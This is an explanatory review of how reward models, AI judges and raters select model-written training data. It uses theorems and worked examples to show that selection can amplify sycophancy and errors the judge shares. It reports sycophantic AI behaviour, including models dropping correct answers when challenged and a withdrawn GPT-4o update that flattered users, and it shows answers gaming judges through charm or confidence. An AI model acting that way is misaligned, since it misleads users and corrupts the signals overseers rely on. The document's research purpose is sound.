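# Can reward models and raters filter a generator's biases out of its training data?

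## How model-written training data are generated, judged and selected

Developers now train language models partly on synthetic data, which is text written by other language models. They use it throughout post-training, the phase that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes models that write prompts, answer them, compare the answers and filter them. Developers use models for this work largely because they are cheaper than people. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent.

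Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, observe that practitioners usually screen out weak samples before training on model-written text. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, name reward models and AI graders as the common filters. Developers hope that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, which Lambert believes is true of both people and models. If so, a filter could catch faults that the writing model could not avoid, but it is much less obvious that judging is easier for every kind of fault.

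### One prompt, from question to training set

The *generator* is the model whose outputs are candidates for training data. The *judge* is whatever scores or selects those outputs. The *student* is the model that developers then train on the selected outputs, and it may be the generator itself, its successor or a different model. *Curation* means keeping some candidates and discarding the rest based on the judge's scores or choices.

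A prompt might ask which country grew the most rice in 2020. The generator picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt yields different answers. Lambert reports that successful pipelines draw ten to thirty answers or more per prompt, but this example uses four. The first names only China, the second names China but gets the size of the harvest wrong, the third names China but also compliments the question, and the fourth names India. The judge reads each answer together with the prompt and gives it a score. The developer adds the highest-scoring answer to a file of thousands chosen the same way, then trains the student to reproduce them word by word, as if people had written them.

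The student never sees the scores or the losing answers. It learns from everything in the answer that won, including whatever the judge overlooked.

*Marathoner* (2026) describes a current pipeline of this kind. The generator, a large model named Kimi K3, attempted 53,000 tasks in three agent programs. The pipeline kept an attempt only if its result passed every unit test (a small program that checks whether other software does what it should). The 40,820 remaining attempts became training data for Qwen3.5-9B, a student model with nine billion parameters. Unit tests are an *external verifier*, a check that does not depend on a model's opinion. Most prompts have no such check, so the developer must rely on the judgment of a person or a model.

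### Three kinds of judge

The first judges were human raters. A rater typically reads two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually reduce the mark to a win or loss before training on it.

Because raters are slow and expensive, developers use their verdicts to build a *reward model*, a model that learns from preference comparisons to give any output a single score. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

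P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 0.4 gives about 60%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability of the choices raters made. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, because only the difference matters. So if all the candidates for a prompt share a fault to the same degree, the fault cannot help the judge choose between them, however heavily the judge penalises it.

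A reward model is normally built from a pretrained language model. The developer replaces the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the standard recipe, which starts from the fine-tuned assistant itself, before reinforcement learning. The judge and the generator can therefore start with the same weights and the same gaps in knowledge. This can lead to *shared error*, a mistake that the generator makes and the judge fails to recognise.

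An *AI judge* is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs, without special training. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt with instructions to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, ignore the order and length of the answers, and finish with a verdict for A, for B or for a tie. Despite these instructions, the length of an answer may still affect the verdict.

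Lambert's book offers the rule of thumb that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI preference data are the reverse. However, it also lists wordiness, formatting habits and flattery among the biases that human preference data can pass on to a model. The low noise of AI judges makes their biases a problem for filtering, because a judge that consistently misses a type of fault will let it through throughout the training data.

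Judges also differ in which samples they reject. Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied a check for unsupported claims and a reward-model filter to the same synthetic data, and the two rejected largely different samples. Describing data as "filtered" is therefore not very informative unless the filter is named.

### Rules for keeping answers

Once the scores exist, the developer needs a rule. Lambert works through an invented case with five prompts and four answers to each:

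| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A score threshold keeps everything at or above a fixed mark. A threshold of 0.6 would keep eight of these twenty answers. *FineInstructions* (2026) uses an AI judge to grade each question-and-answer pair from 1 to 5 and keeps only pairs that score 4 or 5.

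*Best-of-N selection* draws N outputs for a prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Here N is four, so the rule keeps one answer per row, including the 0.6 for prompt 5. Taking the five highest scores in the whole table would instead keep two answers to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5, which changes the mix of subjects in the student's training data as well as the answers. Training on the winners is usually called rejection sampling. A chat service can also use best-of-N without any training, by showing the user the winner.

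People do this kind of selecting without meaning to build a dataset. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) give the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures per request. The user enlarges a favourite, and only enlarged pictures went into a public dataset called JourneyDB. They model the user's choice with an extended Bradley–Terry formula, in which each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to e raised to its score. For the first row of the table, this formula gives the top answer a 32% chance of being picked, whereas best-of-N would pick it every time.

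Preference training needs pairs of answers in which a judge favoured one over the other. The best-known method, direct preference optimization, makes the student more likely to produce the favoured answer relative to the other. It does not need a separately trained reward model, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but a reward model can still supply the labels. In one experiment in *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), GPT-4o mini wrote five answers to each prompt, which makes ten possible pairs, and reward models chose the winners. Preference training keeps the losing answers in the training set as examples of what to avoid.

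Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same scores but need not discard any answers. The student writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty keeps the student close to a frozen copy of an earlier version. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, with a very large number of candidates and an idealised student, one round of training on curated outputs multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to e raised to its score. The ideal solution of RLHF has the same form, so evidence about RLHF also bears on curation, though real training runs only approximate either ideal.

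The choice between filtering and weighting can affect results. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) compared the two on a model that produces text and images. Filtering by a score threshold kept 57.1% of 357,300 samples, while weighting used all of them and gave more weight to samples with high scores. Weighting gave better results on every benchmark reported.

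### Random error, systematic bias and approval-driven distortion

Suppose the generator in the rice harvest example occasionally gets the tonnage wrong, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. These random errors average out over many answers, and for any one prompt the judge will probably have a correct sampled answer to pick.

Now suppose the generator gives the 2010 harvest as the 2020 figure in nearly every answer. This is a *systematic bias*: the errors all go in the same direction, so sampling more answers does little to cancel them. Even a judge that has learned the right figure may have almost no correct answers to select, and a judge that has learned the same outdated figure won't flag the error.

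*Approval-driven distortion* is a habit that a model learned because raters liked it, even though it did not improve the answers. Flattery and padding are the usual examples. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) includes an exchange in which ChatGPT correctly names China as the largest rice producer of 2020. The user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" ChatGPT apologises, thanks the user and changes its answer to India. When Sharma and colleagues challenged Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, in this way, it wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

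The behaviour in that exchange is *sycophancy*, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measure it by taking only prompts that convey a false belief, scoring each answer from 0 to 1 for how strongly it endorses that belief, and averaging the scores. Wrong answers that come from ignorance do not count when the user has conveyed no belief.

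Calling a sycophantic answer an approval-driven distortion is a claim about its cause, and that claim can be wrong. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that models rely too heavily on everything in their prompt, including the user's opinion. When a user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, the models chose the source's answer more often, which approval-seeking alone would not predict. The evidence from preference data is also mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that the answers raters preferred were only somewhat more validating on average, and that the largest gaps often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Approval probably explains some sycophancy, but a single sycophantic answer can't show how much.

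### Model collapse

Public worry about synthetic data began with a different problem, *model collapse*, which is the loss of quality or diversity when developers train models repeatedly on unselected model output. A 2023 preprint by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described an early stage, in which a model loses rare cases, and a late stage, in which it blurs distinct kinds of data together. *Nature* published a version of the paper as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). Its most quoted example, which Nature Asia retells, starts from a passage about medieval architecture and ends, by the ninth generation of retraining, with a list of jackrabbits.

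A later paper, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), found that collapse did not occur when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing them. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues counted eight definitions of the term in 28 publications. They concluded that developers can readily avoid several of the most prominent scenarios, but they still regard the loss of rare cases as a real danger.

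As Yi and colleagues point out, most of these studies had no judge to filter the generator's output. A pipeline could avoid collapse, producing fluent and varied text in every generation, and still pass the same bias from one model to the next.

### What selection can do to a bias

Selection can reduce a generator's bias, leave it unchanged or amplify it. Shapira and colleagues show that the outcome depends on whether biased answers are over-represented among the high scorers. Suppose a generator endorses a user's false belief in 20 of every 100 answers. Among the answers kept after curation, the rate may fall to 10 in 100 if the judge gives such answers lower scores and has better ones to choose from. It may stay at 20 if the judge scores them the same as other answers, or rise to 30 if the judge scores them higher.

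The same judge can reduce one bias and increase another. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers more strongly against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy rose and others fell. So it makes little sense to ask whether a pipeline "removes bias" in general.

A rise in average quality does not show that curation has reduced a bias either. Suppose that 100 of the generator's answers contain 50 faults, of which 20 are sycophancy and 30 are careless factual slips. Curation cuts the slips to 10 but raises the sycophantic answers to 30. The total falls to 40, so any measure that weighs the two faults equally will show an improvement, although sycophancy has risen by half. An improvement in the judge's own score is even weaker evidence, because the highest-scoring of N answers can never score below the average of the N, whatever the judge rewards.

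Something like this happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated evaluations generally looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. The user trial was a particularly poor way to find it, since people often like being agreed with.

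To find out which outcome occurred, a researcher has to measure the bias before and after selection, using something other than the judge that selected the answers. If a student has been trained, the experiment also needs a control. Lambert's suggested exercises pair every run on reward-selected answers with a run on randomly chosen ones. Without the random run, the researcher can't tell whether a bias in the student came from the judge's choices or from the generator's prose, and a better judge would fix only the first.

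## What one round of selection does to a bias: the mathematics

Suppose 30% of a generator's answers are sycophantic, and the judge keeps 60% of those but only 40% of the others. Of 1,000 answers, 180 sycophantic ones and 280 others survive, so 39% of the kept data are sycophantic. If the judge reverses those rates, the share falls to 22%. If it keeps both kinds at the same rate, the share stays at 30%.

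The rule is easier to see in odds. The generator writes 3 sycophantic answers for every 7 others, and selection multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two acceptance rates. Here the ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, so the odds become 4.5 to 7. The filter's overall strictness doesn't affect the result if the ratio stays the same. A judge that keeps 6% of the sycophantic answers and 4% of the others discards 95% of the data, but the rest is still 39% sycophantic.

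Most judges give scores instead of a yes or no, and a developer can choose how strongly to select for high-scoring answers. Shapira and colleagues extend the same arithmetic to scores. They write about sycophancy, but their theorems on selection hold for any measurable trait of an answer.

### Weighting answers by their scores

They start from the ideal solution of RLHF. For a prompt x, it gives each answer y the probability

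π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y)) / Z.

Here π_base(y | x) is the probability that the original generator writes y, and r(x, y) is the judge's score. The number β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Z is the average of e^(β · r) over the generator's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With β at 0, the probabilities stay the same. With β at 1, the ratio of an answer's probability to that of an answer scoring one point lower grows by a factor of about 2.7, and with β at 2 by a factor of about 7.4.

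Now let g mark the behaviour of interest, with g = 1 for a sycophantic answer and g = 0 for any other. After the reweighting, the average of g is the old average of g · e^(β · r), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g gives the central theorem:

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(β · r)) / Z.

The covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Since Z is always positive, a behaviour grows exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated score among the generator's own answers to the prompt. If p is the share of answers that show the behaviour, the formula becomes

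change in p = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(β · r) among sycophantic answers and m₀ is the average among the rest. Acceptance rates can stand in for these weights, which brings back the first example: 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.46 is 0.09, the rise from 30% to 39%.

Under the theorem, selection can increase sycophancy even if the judge does not reward flattery itself. For example, a judge that rewards only length will increase sycophancy if the sycophantic answers happen to be longer.

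The factor p · (1 − p) is small when nearly all of a generator's answers agree. Shapira and colleagues infer that a generator confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is almost immune to amplification. This seems right when selection is modest, since a weight ratio of 1.5 raises a 1% rate of sycophancy only to 1.5%. But a weight ratio of 100 would raise it to 50%.

### The test for weak pressure

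When β is small, e^(β · r) is close to 1 + β · r, and the change in the behaviour is close to β · Cov(g, r). A yes-or-no behaviour such as sycophancy then grows on a prompt if the sycophantic answers have a higher average score than the others (the *mean-gap condition*), and shrinks if they have a lower one. For sycophancy to grow over a whole set of prompts, the covariance averaged across them must be positive, so sycophancy can rise overall while falling on many individual prompts.

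A developer can check this condition before training anything by scoring a batch of answers and comparing two averages. But the condition guarantees the direction only up to some level of pressure, which the theorem does not give.

### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N looks only at rank. Let U(y) be the share of the generator's answers that score no higher than y. To win, y has to beat the other N − 1 draws, which happens with probability U(y)^(N−1), and any of the N draws might have been y. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of y by N · U(y)^(N−1), and

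change in the average of g = N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

This formula describes the actual procedure as long as no two answers tie, whereas the RLHF formula describes an ideal limit. With N at 4, an answer of median rank becomes half as common and one at the 99th percentile becomes 3.9 times as common. With N at 16, the median answer almost disappears and the one at the 99th percentile becomes 13.8 times as common. The larger N mostly benefits answers at the very top of the ranking. An answer at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as common with N at 4 and only 3.3 times as common with N at 16.

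Best-of-N and exponential weighting can give different results for the same set of scores, because best-of-N uses only their ranking, while exponential weighting also depends on the gaps between them. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that a softened version of best-of-N, which picks among n candidates at random but favors high scores, approaches exponential weighting as n grows, with the distance between the two distributions shrinking in proportion to 1/n. Ordinary best-of-N with a fixed N has no such guarantee.

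### Rare high scores can reverse the direction

Suppose again that 30% of answers are sycophantic. Every honest answer scores 1. Nine in ten sycophantic answers score 0, but the tenth is so charming that it scores 5. The sycophantic answers average 0.5, well below the honest ones, so the mean-gap condition predicts that weak pressure will reduce sycophancy. It does, but the reduction does not last:

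| Selection | Sycophantic share |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Exponential, β = 0.2 | 29% |
| Exponential, β = 0.5 | 36% |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 71% |
| Best of 4 | 12% |
| Best of 16 | 39% |
| Best of 64 | 86% |

Only 3% of the answers are charming. A set of four draws usually contains none of them, so an honest answer wins. With 64 draws, there is at least one charming answer about 86% of the time, and a charming answer wins whenever one is present. A developer who tested this judge with four candidates per prompt would conclude that it removes sycophancy, and might then move to 64 candidates for better data.

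Shapira and colleagues work through the opposite case, in which a judge scores honest answers lower on average but gives a few of them very high scores, so strong selection favors honesty. Because strong selection can reverse the average preference in either direction, a developer can't tell from average scores alone what a heavily selected dataset will contain, and has to look at the answers with scores near the top.

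With real judges, stronger selection can eventually reduce quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) plots best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for several reward models. Accuracy improves at first as N increases and then declines.

How common such reversals are depends on how often the judge makes extreme mistakes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true quality plus an error, and keeps only answers that score above a rising threshold. Suppose the error is independent of quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning huge errors are not especially rare, the kept answers eventually become no better on average than unselected ones, because very high scores are almost always due to huge errors. If the error is light-tailed and quality has no upper bound, the average quality of the kept answers grows without limit.

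Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring about selection in general but less so about flattery, because the favourable theorem assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is unlikely in practice. An approval-driven distortion such as flattery violates that assumption, since the same sentence raises the score and makes the answer worse.

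The top-ranked answers can also be better than the rest. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that, with enough samples, the accuracy of picking the top-scoring answer depends on how many of the very highest scorers are right, while the accuracy of picking at random among accepted answers depends on the average accuracy of those answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, picking the top-scoring answer from one combined judge gave 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for picking among answers that AI judges accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top-score rule gave about 43%, compared with 46–49% for a single AI judge's verdict.

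### How rater bias gets into the scores

A reward model learns its scores from raters' comparisons, so Shapira and colleagues ask which comparisons produce a gap in favour of agreement. Only *mixed pairs*, in which one answer endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it, can produce this gap. A rater's choice between two flattering answers doesn't change how flattery as a whole scores relative to correction.

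For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. The bias statistic B is the average of log(P / (1 − P)), the log-odds of that preference, over all mixed pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices and the reward model has unlimited data, B equals the mean gap in learned scores. A positive B therefore means weak optimisation will increase sycophancy.

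A simple count of how often raters choose agreement can't replace B, because the two can have opposite signs. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are so grovelling that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, at about −0.09, because near-certain defeats affect the average far more than narrow wins. The reward model would therefore score corrections higher on average.

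Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, and then B can be positive while the learned gap is negative. Shapira and colleagues construct an example of this with four answers. They also prove that if every mixed-pair probability, real or modelled, lies between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's estimates of these probabilities are off by ε on average, the learned gap is at least B − ε / (δ · (1 − δ)). With δ at 0.1 and ε at 0.02, a B above 0.22 guarantees a gap in favour of agreement. That corresponds to a mild preference, with raters choosing the agreeing answer about 56% of the time in every mixed pair.

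Balancing the opinions in the prompts does not fix this bias, because it need not favour either side of a debate. If raters reward agreement with a climate sceptic in one conversation and with an alarmist in the next, the reward model will still learn to favour agreement, even if the dataset is balanced.

Shapira and colleagues only sketch why raters would favour agreement. Raters may find agreement kinder, or they may hold the user's false belief themselves. If the second explanation matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as happens with a thumbs-up button in a chat product. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

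Checking raters against one another would not necessarily help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can push many raters in the same direction. Quality control based on disagreement between raters will miss a bias they share.

### An agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose to leave the reward model as it is and subtract a penalty for agreement. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's belief and 0 if it does not. On prompts that convey a false belief, the corrected score is r − λ · A, with

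λ = max(0, log(m₁ / m₀) / β).

In the charming-answers example with β = 1, λ is 1.76. Subtracting 1.76 from the score of every sycophantic answer brings their share back from 71% to 30%. At β = 0.2 the share was already falling, so λ is 0 and the scores don't change.

This correction gives the policy that is closest to the uncorrected RLHF solution while being no more sycophantic than the original generator. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy but does not reduce it, so a generator that starts at 30% sycophancy stays at 30%.

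Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical at scale. A single λ for all false-belief prompts is practical, but it controls only the average, so sycophancy may still rise on some prompts. Shapira and colleagues did not test their own minimal version, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

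The harder requirement is a detector that can recognise agreement and identify the user's belief as false. Users and models often express agreement through framing instead of a plain yes, and heavy optimisation will favour whatever forms of agreement the detector misses. If the detector has the same misconception as the user, it will not apply the penalty on those prompts, where the generator may well need it.

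### What the experiments found

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from sources including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, in versions that add pressure from the user. Some prompts suggest an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"). Others use the "Are you sure?" challenge that made ChatGPT change its answer about rice.

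The model generated 128 answers to each prompt, 64 under a system instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar across the question sets and all three reward models, including the largest, and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges. On the other 60–70% of prompts, the reward models favoured correction on average, so they should reduce sycophancy more often than they increase it, at least under weak pressure.

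To test the predicted direction, Shapira and colleagues then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N with a different generator, a Llama 3 model without preference training. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. The theorems make this outcome likely once the gap is known, but this generator was not instructed to flatter or correct, so the result suggests that a gap measured on staged answers carries over to ordinary ones.

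A version of the same Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original across the full set of prompts. This is weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning does much more than select among finished answers.

The 30–40% figure also calls for some caution, because the two system instructions may have produced differences in tone or length as well as agreement, and the experiment did not control for tone or length. Some prompts are odd tests of false belief, such as one that asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

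### Errors that the judge shares

The same arithmetic applies to plain mistakes. Suppose a generator is right 70% of the time. Another 20% of its answers are wrong in ways the judge often catches, so it keeps only 30% of them. The last 10% are wrong in ways the judge also gets wrong, so it keeps 90% of them, the same share as for correct answers.

| | Generator | After one round | After two rounds | Limit |
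|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 80.8% | 85.1% | 87.5% |
| Wrong, often caught | 20% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Wrong, shared with the judge | 10% | 11.5% | 12.2% | 12.5% |

One round cuts total error from 30% to 19%, which any accuracy benchmark would show as an improvement. But shared errors rise from 10% to 11.5% of answers, and from a third of all errors to 60%. The judge keeps correct answers and shared errors at the same rate, so their ratio stays at 7 to 1 however many rounds the developer runs. Once all the other errors are gone, shared errors still make up one answer in eight.

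Drawing more candidates does not help. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that draws N answers to a task and picks at random among those the judge accepts. If s is the chance that a draw passes and a is the chance that it passes and is correct, the system succeeds with probability

(a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a / s. Here that is 0.63 / 0.78, or 81%, which matches the share of correct answers after one round in the table.

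Adding judges helps only if it improves the ratio between the acceptance rates. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen AI judge with a majority of nine such verdicts. On GPQA, the majority accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. But voting raises the chance that an answer gets whichever verdict most judges would give it, even if that verdict is wrong. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers had fooled at least six of the eight judges, so the majority accepted 5% more wrong answers and only 3% more correct ones.

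Harder questions raise the share of wrong answers in the accepted data, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) considers a judge that passes every correct answer and a fraction ε of wrong ones. If the generator is right with probability α, the share of wrong answers among those accepted is (1 − α) · ε / (α + (1 − α) · ε). With ε at 10%, that share is 9% for a generator that is right half the time and 66% for one that is right 5% of the time.

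Rao and colleagues had human experts recheck a sample of the accepted mathematics answers. The experts rejected 28% of them on problems where the first accepted answer came within two attempts, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Two AI judges also rechecked accepted answers, and the stricter one found only about half as many errors as the experts. An audit by another AI judge would therefore have made the dataset look much cleaner than it was.

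The 12.5% limit in the table holds only if acceptance rates stay constant, but they may well change as the generator improves. Iyengar reports that with 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a stronger Llama model passed a fixed score threshold more often than wrong answers from a weaker one. Resetting the threshold for each generator removed the difference. Ordinary unit tests have no threshold to reset. On one set of programming problems, they passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o.

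### Two limits of selection

Selection cannot supply answers that the generator never writes. Every formula above multiplies the generator's probabilities by a weight, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. Rare answers are nearly as hard to recover when N is small. If the generator gives the right answer 1% of the time, best-of-16 with a perfect judge returns it about 15% of the time.

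Average accuracy can hide how many prompts are in this position. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a typical problem from one mathematics set 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Researchers still dispute how far this limit extends to reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. Before this training, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts, which suggests that the training mostly made existing solutions more likely. The paper also argues that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

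*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that increasing the weight of answers a base model already favoured gave no consistent gain on hard competition problems. Using the RL-trained model's choice of word or word fragment at about 4% of positions recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning changes the generator repeatedly, so later answers may be ones the original model would hardly ever produce, whereas a single pass of filtering can only select from the answers the original model has produced.

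Training on selected answers can also make a model lose solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes models that beat the base model on the first attempt but solve fewer distinct problems over many attempts. A model usually needs outside help to widen the range of problems it can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds small amounts of guidance from a teacher model on problems at the edge of the student's ability, so that correct answers appear often enough for the reward to reinforce them.

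Selection also has no effect on a bias that is unrelated to the judge's scores. The covariance is then zero, so the expected share of biased answers stays the same at any N and any β. If a generator gives the 2010 rice harvest as the 2020 figure in 80% of its answers, and the judge cannot tell which figure is right, about 80% of the selected answers will still contain the error.

However, the judge has to be indifferent to everything that accompanies the bias, as well as to the bias itself. Suppose the judge can't tell which figure about rice is outdated but scores confident prose higher, and the generator writes more confidently when it gives the outdated figure. The outdated figure will then become more common.

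### What the idealised policy leaves out

The theorems about exponential weighting treat each prompt separately and describe a student that matches the ideal formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training has finite preference data, limited model capacity and limited computing power, any of which could alter the predicted effect. The best-of-N theorem is exact about the selected answers, but it does not cover what a student learns from them.

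The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, shows what is missing. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a review of biological evolution, before building a different model for AI systems that design their successors. For any trait z,

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + average of (z′ − z) among the selected,

where w is the selection weight divided by its average, and z′ is the average trait of the offspring. With w = e^(β · r) / Z, the covariance is the one in the theorem of Shapira and colleagues. The remaining term measures how offspring differ from the parents that selection favoured. Harris calls it the mutation term, and the theorems about selection set it to zero.

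For synthetic data, the learning term is the difference between the selected answers and what the student writes after training on them. In the first example, selection raised sycophancy from 30% to 39%. If the trained student is sycophantic in 45% of its answers, selection accounts for 9 points of the rise and learning for the other 6. The learning term could also be negative. A student uses one set of weights for all its prompts, so flattery learned from questions about poetry may spread to questions about medicine, and accuracy learned on easy facts may carry over to harder ones. The generator's outputs and the judge's scores are enough to calculate the selection term, but measuring the learning term requires training a student.

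## What repeated rounds of selection converge to

One round of selection may barely change a bias, but small effects compound in a retraining loop, where each round's student becomes the next round's generator. Suppose 30% of a generator's answers are flattering, and the judge scores flattering answers 0.1 points above the rest. With exponential weighting at β = 1, one round raises the flattering share to 32%. After ten rounds it is 54%, and after fifty it is 98%.

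Ferbach and colleagues worked out an early theory of such loops. In each round, someone picks one of K outputs according to the extended Bradley–Terry formula, which favours outputs with a higher score r. The developer then trains the next generator only on the picks. A round can make an output at most K times as common, so a small K slows the loop. With a very large K, t rounds have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty of weight 1/t for departing from the initial generator.

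Many rounds of weak selection therefore add up to strong selection. In the earlier example of rare, charming sycophantic answers, one round at β = 0.2 lowered sycophancy from 30% to 29%. Five such rounds are equivalent to one round at β = 1, which raises sycophancy from 30% to 71%. A developer who checked only the first round would wrongly conclude that repeating the selection reduces sycophancy.

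Ferbach and colleagues also prove a minimum rate of progress. If r_max is the highest possible score, then in each round

increase in the average of e^r ≥ ((K − 1) / K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r_max).

Suppose K is 4, and e^r is 2 for half the outputs and 1 for the rest. The variance of e^r is 0.25, so its average must rise by at least 0.094. Once 90% of outputs have the higher value, the variance is 0.09 and the guaranteed rise is only 0.034. The loop slows as scores become more alike. In the long run, the average reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero.

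### What survives among the highest-scoring outputs

The loop converges to a distribution containing only the outputs with the highest score, in the same proportions to one another as in the initial generator's distribution. The theorem requires that the initial generator produce top-scoring outputs with positive probability.

A bias can therefore survive any number of rounds. Suppose 40% of a generator's answers give an outdated figure for the rice harvest, but only 25% of its top-scoring answers do. Repeated selection lowers the share to 25%, where it stays. If the outdated figure had nothing to do with the score, 40% of the top-scoring answers would contain it, and the share would stay at 40%. The shared errors in the earlier example levelled off at 12.5% for the same reason.

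Reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, but over a realistic number of rounds a tiny gap works much like a tie. A gap of 0.01 takes a hundred rounds to multiply the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by 2.7. The theorem also assumes an idealised student. With finite data, the proportions among tied outputs would drift by chance, and rare outputs could disappear.

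Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs. In each round, they had an image generator produce 50,000 images and used simulated choices to select 2,500 for retraining it. When the score was a classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator's output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds.

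The next experiment is closer to how a developer might filter data for quality. It scored each sample by the classifier's confidence in its best guess. This rule doesn't specify a preferred class, but the class proportions still became more unequal over the rounds because the classifier is typically more confident about some classes than others. A judge that scores text for clarity or confidence could shift the mix of subjects in the same way.

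### Mixing in real data

Developers can add real data in every round to keep the effects of selection from growing unchecked. When Ferbach and colleagues repeated the confidence experiment with one curated image for every two real ones, the proportions of the classes stayed roughly equal. The average score still rose before levelling off.

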